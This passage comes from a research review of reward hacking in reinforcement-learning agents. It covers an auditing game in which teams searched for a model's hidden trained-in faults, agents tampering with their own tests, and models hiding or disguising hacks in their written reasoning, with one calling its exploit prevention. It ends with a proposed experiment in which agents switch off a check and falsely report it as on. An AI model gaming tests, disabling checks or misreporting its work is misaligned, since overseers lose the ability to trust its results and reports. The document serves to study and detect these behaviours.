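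| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Odd behaviours, then the same internal feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without the tool for finding features | Leading prompts, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failed | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Team 1's researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features became active. One of those features led the researcher to the invented documents.

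Team 3 wrote the start of a private-looking note about things the model should remember not to mention, and let the model continue it. Hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team also found the documents by luck, when it searched the data for a fictional name from one training example. The same name appeared in an invented document, probably because the models that wrote these texts reused the same few names.

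Team 4 found less than 15% of the behaviours. The model rated its own tendency to flatter at 8.5 out of 10, but without the data the team could not rule out that Anthropic had trained each odd behaviour directly. Conversation can sometimes work despite the team's failure, since the model would describe the Oxford study in detail to anyone who asked about it.

The audit was probably easier than a real one in one respect, because every successful team found documents that stated the faults outright. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced some uses of the sparse autoencoder. When an agent discovers a hack by trial and error, there may be no document that describes it. The closest equivalent would be a record of the agent's attempts, so developers who want to audit a training run should store all of them, including those that scored badly. The hours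 each team took are weak evidence about which technique is faster, because there were only four teams and they differed in size.

### Look for signatures in behaviour

If researchers know what a hack looks like, they can search for it in the agent's behavior. In Boat Race, a plot of the squares that GPT-5-mini visited showed it moving between the same two from step 36 onwards. Researchers can easily repeat such a check thousands of times, but it detects only hacks that someone has described.

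Researchers also have to decide what counts as a hack. *SimHack* applies the label to any program that tampers with its own tests, whether it passes only because of the tampering, fails anyway, or has a correct solution. Only the first kind earns reward through the loophole, so the share of attempts labelled as hacks can be higher than the share that earn reward this way.

Ordinary records often don't show whether a hacking attempt succeeded, so finding out requires extra logging while the agent runs. *BenchShield* (2026) examines 456 records of language-model agents working on benchmark tasks and finds hacking in 314 of them. For almost all of the hacking attempts, the original record did not show whether the exploit had affected the reward. Some attempts relied on weaknesses that the checking program did not have.

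An agent's written reasoning is a poor guide to the strategy it has found. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning led four language models to hack coding tasks even under instructions that forbade it. Under those instructions, the models often hid or disguised the hack in their reasoning, and one described its use of an exploit as preventing reward hacking. Even when nothing in training encouraged concealment, some of the reasoning left out hacks that were visible in the code. Researchers therefore need to label the action and the explanation separately and count how often they don't match.

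### Repeat the run with different seeds

A single run can show a strategy that an agent is able to learn, but many runs are needed to show which one it usually learns. In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, a paper on using reinforcement learning to model animals, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of reporting only the best or average run. They describe the "hot stove effect", in which an early bad result makes a learner avoid an option and so never discover that it is usually good. Chance events early in training can therefore lead identical agents to different strategies, some of them equally successful.

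An average hack rate doesn't show how much the runs differ. If hacks make up half of all attempts across ten runs, every agent may be hacking half the time, or five agents may always hack and five never. Only in the second case could a developer avoid the hack by keeping an agent from one of the other five runs.

Runs in the language-model experiments already vary this much. With the word-overlap reward, one of the small search agents collapsed between steps 130 and 190, while another run with the same reward reached the highest score in the study. In Absent Supervisor, two of Çağatan and Zhao's three 7-billion-parameter runs learned the shortcut and the third stalled.

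A few clean runs are weak evidence of safety. If none of three runs hacks, the true share of runs that would hack could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit falls to 26% with ten clean runs and about 10% with 30.

### Date the first appearance and the spread

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, show when a strategy became common but are worse at showing when it first appeared. If a hack occurs in one attempt out of 1,000, a test of 300 attempts from a checkpoint will miss it 74% of the time. The training attempts are a better source because they must include the first hack that could have influenced learning. Researchers can date that hack exactly if they have a label for every attempt, as in *SimHack*.

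The same change can affect the dates of the first hack and its breakout differently. When Wong and colleagues gave partial credit, the first hack came no later, but it took slightly longer to break out. A reader who saw only the breakout date could have mistaken this slower spread for later discovery.

In the *BenchShield* records, the typical first attempt at an exploit within an episode came 60% of the way through the agent's work, and the typical first success came 76% of the way through. A monitor that reads only the opening steps would therefore miss most exploits. These figures don't measure when in training the agents learned to exploit.

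### An experiment to isolate density and timing

No experiment described here varies each property of the reward separately while measuring all these outcomes. This could be done in a small invented environment. At step 0, the agent can switch off an automatic check or leave it on. It then produces four pieces of work, each taking two steps, and at step 9 it reports whether it left the check on. Empty work passes only if the check is off, so the shortcut is to switch off the check and hand in empty work. Every episode lasts 40 steps, and a log not used in training records the agent's actions.

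The experiment varies four properties, with two settings each, in all 16 combinations:

| Property | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time density | One payment | Four equal payments |
| Grading | Full reward if all four pieces pass, otherwise nothing | A quarter of the reward for each piece that passes |
| Payment delay | 8 steps on average | 28 steps on average |
| Optimisation horizon | The whole episode | One step too short to credit switching off the check |

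With the short delay, the four rewards arrive at steps 10, 12, 14 and 16, each eight steps after its piece of work. The single reward arrives at step 13, also an average of eight steps after the work. With the long delay, every reward arrives 20 steps later than it does with the short delay.

Four honest, correct pieces earn 1 point under every rule. The shortcut always earns 0.8 in one version of the experiment and 1.2 in another, so the best possible return is 1 in the first version and 1.2 in the second, regardless of the other settings. Agents that settle on the shortcut in the first version have explored too little, whereas in the second the shortcut earns more than honest work.

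Each control removes a different confound:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Fixed returns for honest work and the shortcut | A reward rule encouraging the shortcut just by paying more for it |
| Equal average delay for one payment and four | Frequent payments working better only because they come sooner |
| Fixed episode length and no discount | The shortcut gaining by ending early, or late payments losing value |
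| No payment until the work is over | The agent adjusting its work to rewards it has already received |
| A short horizon that still reaches every piece of work | An agent looking safe because it learned nothing |
| The same starting policy and number of attempts | Some agents having more chances to find the shortcut |
| A separate log of actions | Equal rewards or different scales concealing the strategy |

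The short horizon has to change with the reward schedule. It is 12 steps for the single reward and 9 for the four rewards, and the long delay adds 20 steps to either. If the horizon were fixed at 12 steps, every long-delayed reward would fall beyond the horizon, and the agent could learn neither strategy.

The grading rules still differ in how much they reward honest work. If each honest piece passes 90% of the time, honest work earns an average of 0.9 with partial credit but 0.66 under the all-or-nothing rule. This difference is part of the effect of grading, so the experiment should keep it and record how much each strategy earns during training.

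The learner should use an algorithm that assigns credit step by step, such as PPO. Basic GRPO uses only the total reward for each attempt, so with the full horizon, changing the number or delay of rewards should make no difference if the total stays the same. A few GRPO runs would be a useful check, because any consistent difference would point to a fault in the experiment.

Ten seeds per combination make 160 runs for each version. Each property then has 80 runs at each setting, which gives about a three-in-four chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of runs that end with the shortcut. Testing whether two properties reinforce each other would take more runs.

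For every run, the researchers would report four results:

- **First discovery:** how many attempts came before the first one in which the shortcut earned reward.
- **Spread:** how many more attempts passed before the shortcut made up half of them, with runs that never got there counted separately.
- **Final share:** how often the agent used the shortcut at the end, shown run by run.
- **Concealment:** how often an agent that had switched off the check reported that it was on.

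Admitting to the shortcut would reduce the attempt's rewards by a tenth in every condition, which gives agents a reason to conceal it. An agent could avoid the reduction by falsely reporting that it didn't use the shortcut, so the best achievable return would stay the same.

An experiment with a single environment cannot test every way a learner might develop a hidden strategy. In the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking becomes dominant only when training includes enough different environments. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with several environments and the same total amount of training, then giving copies of the trained models opposite beliefs about the grader.
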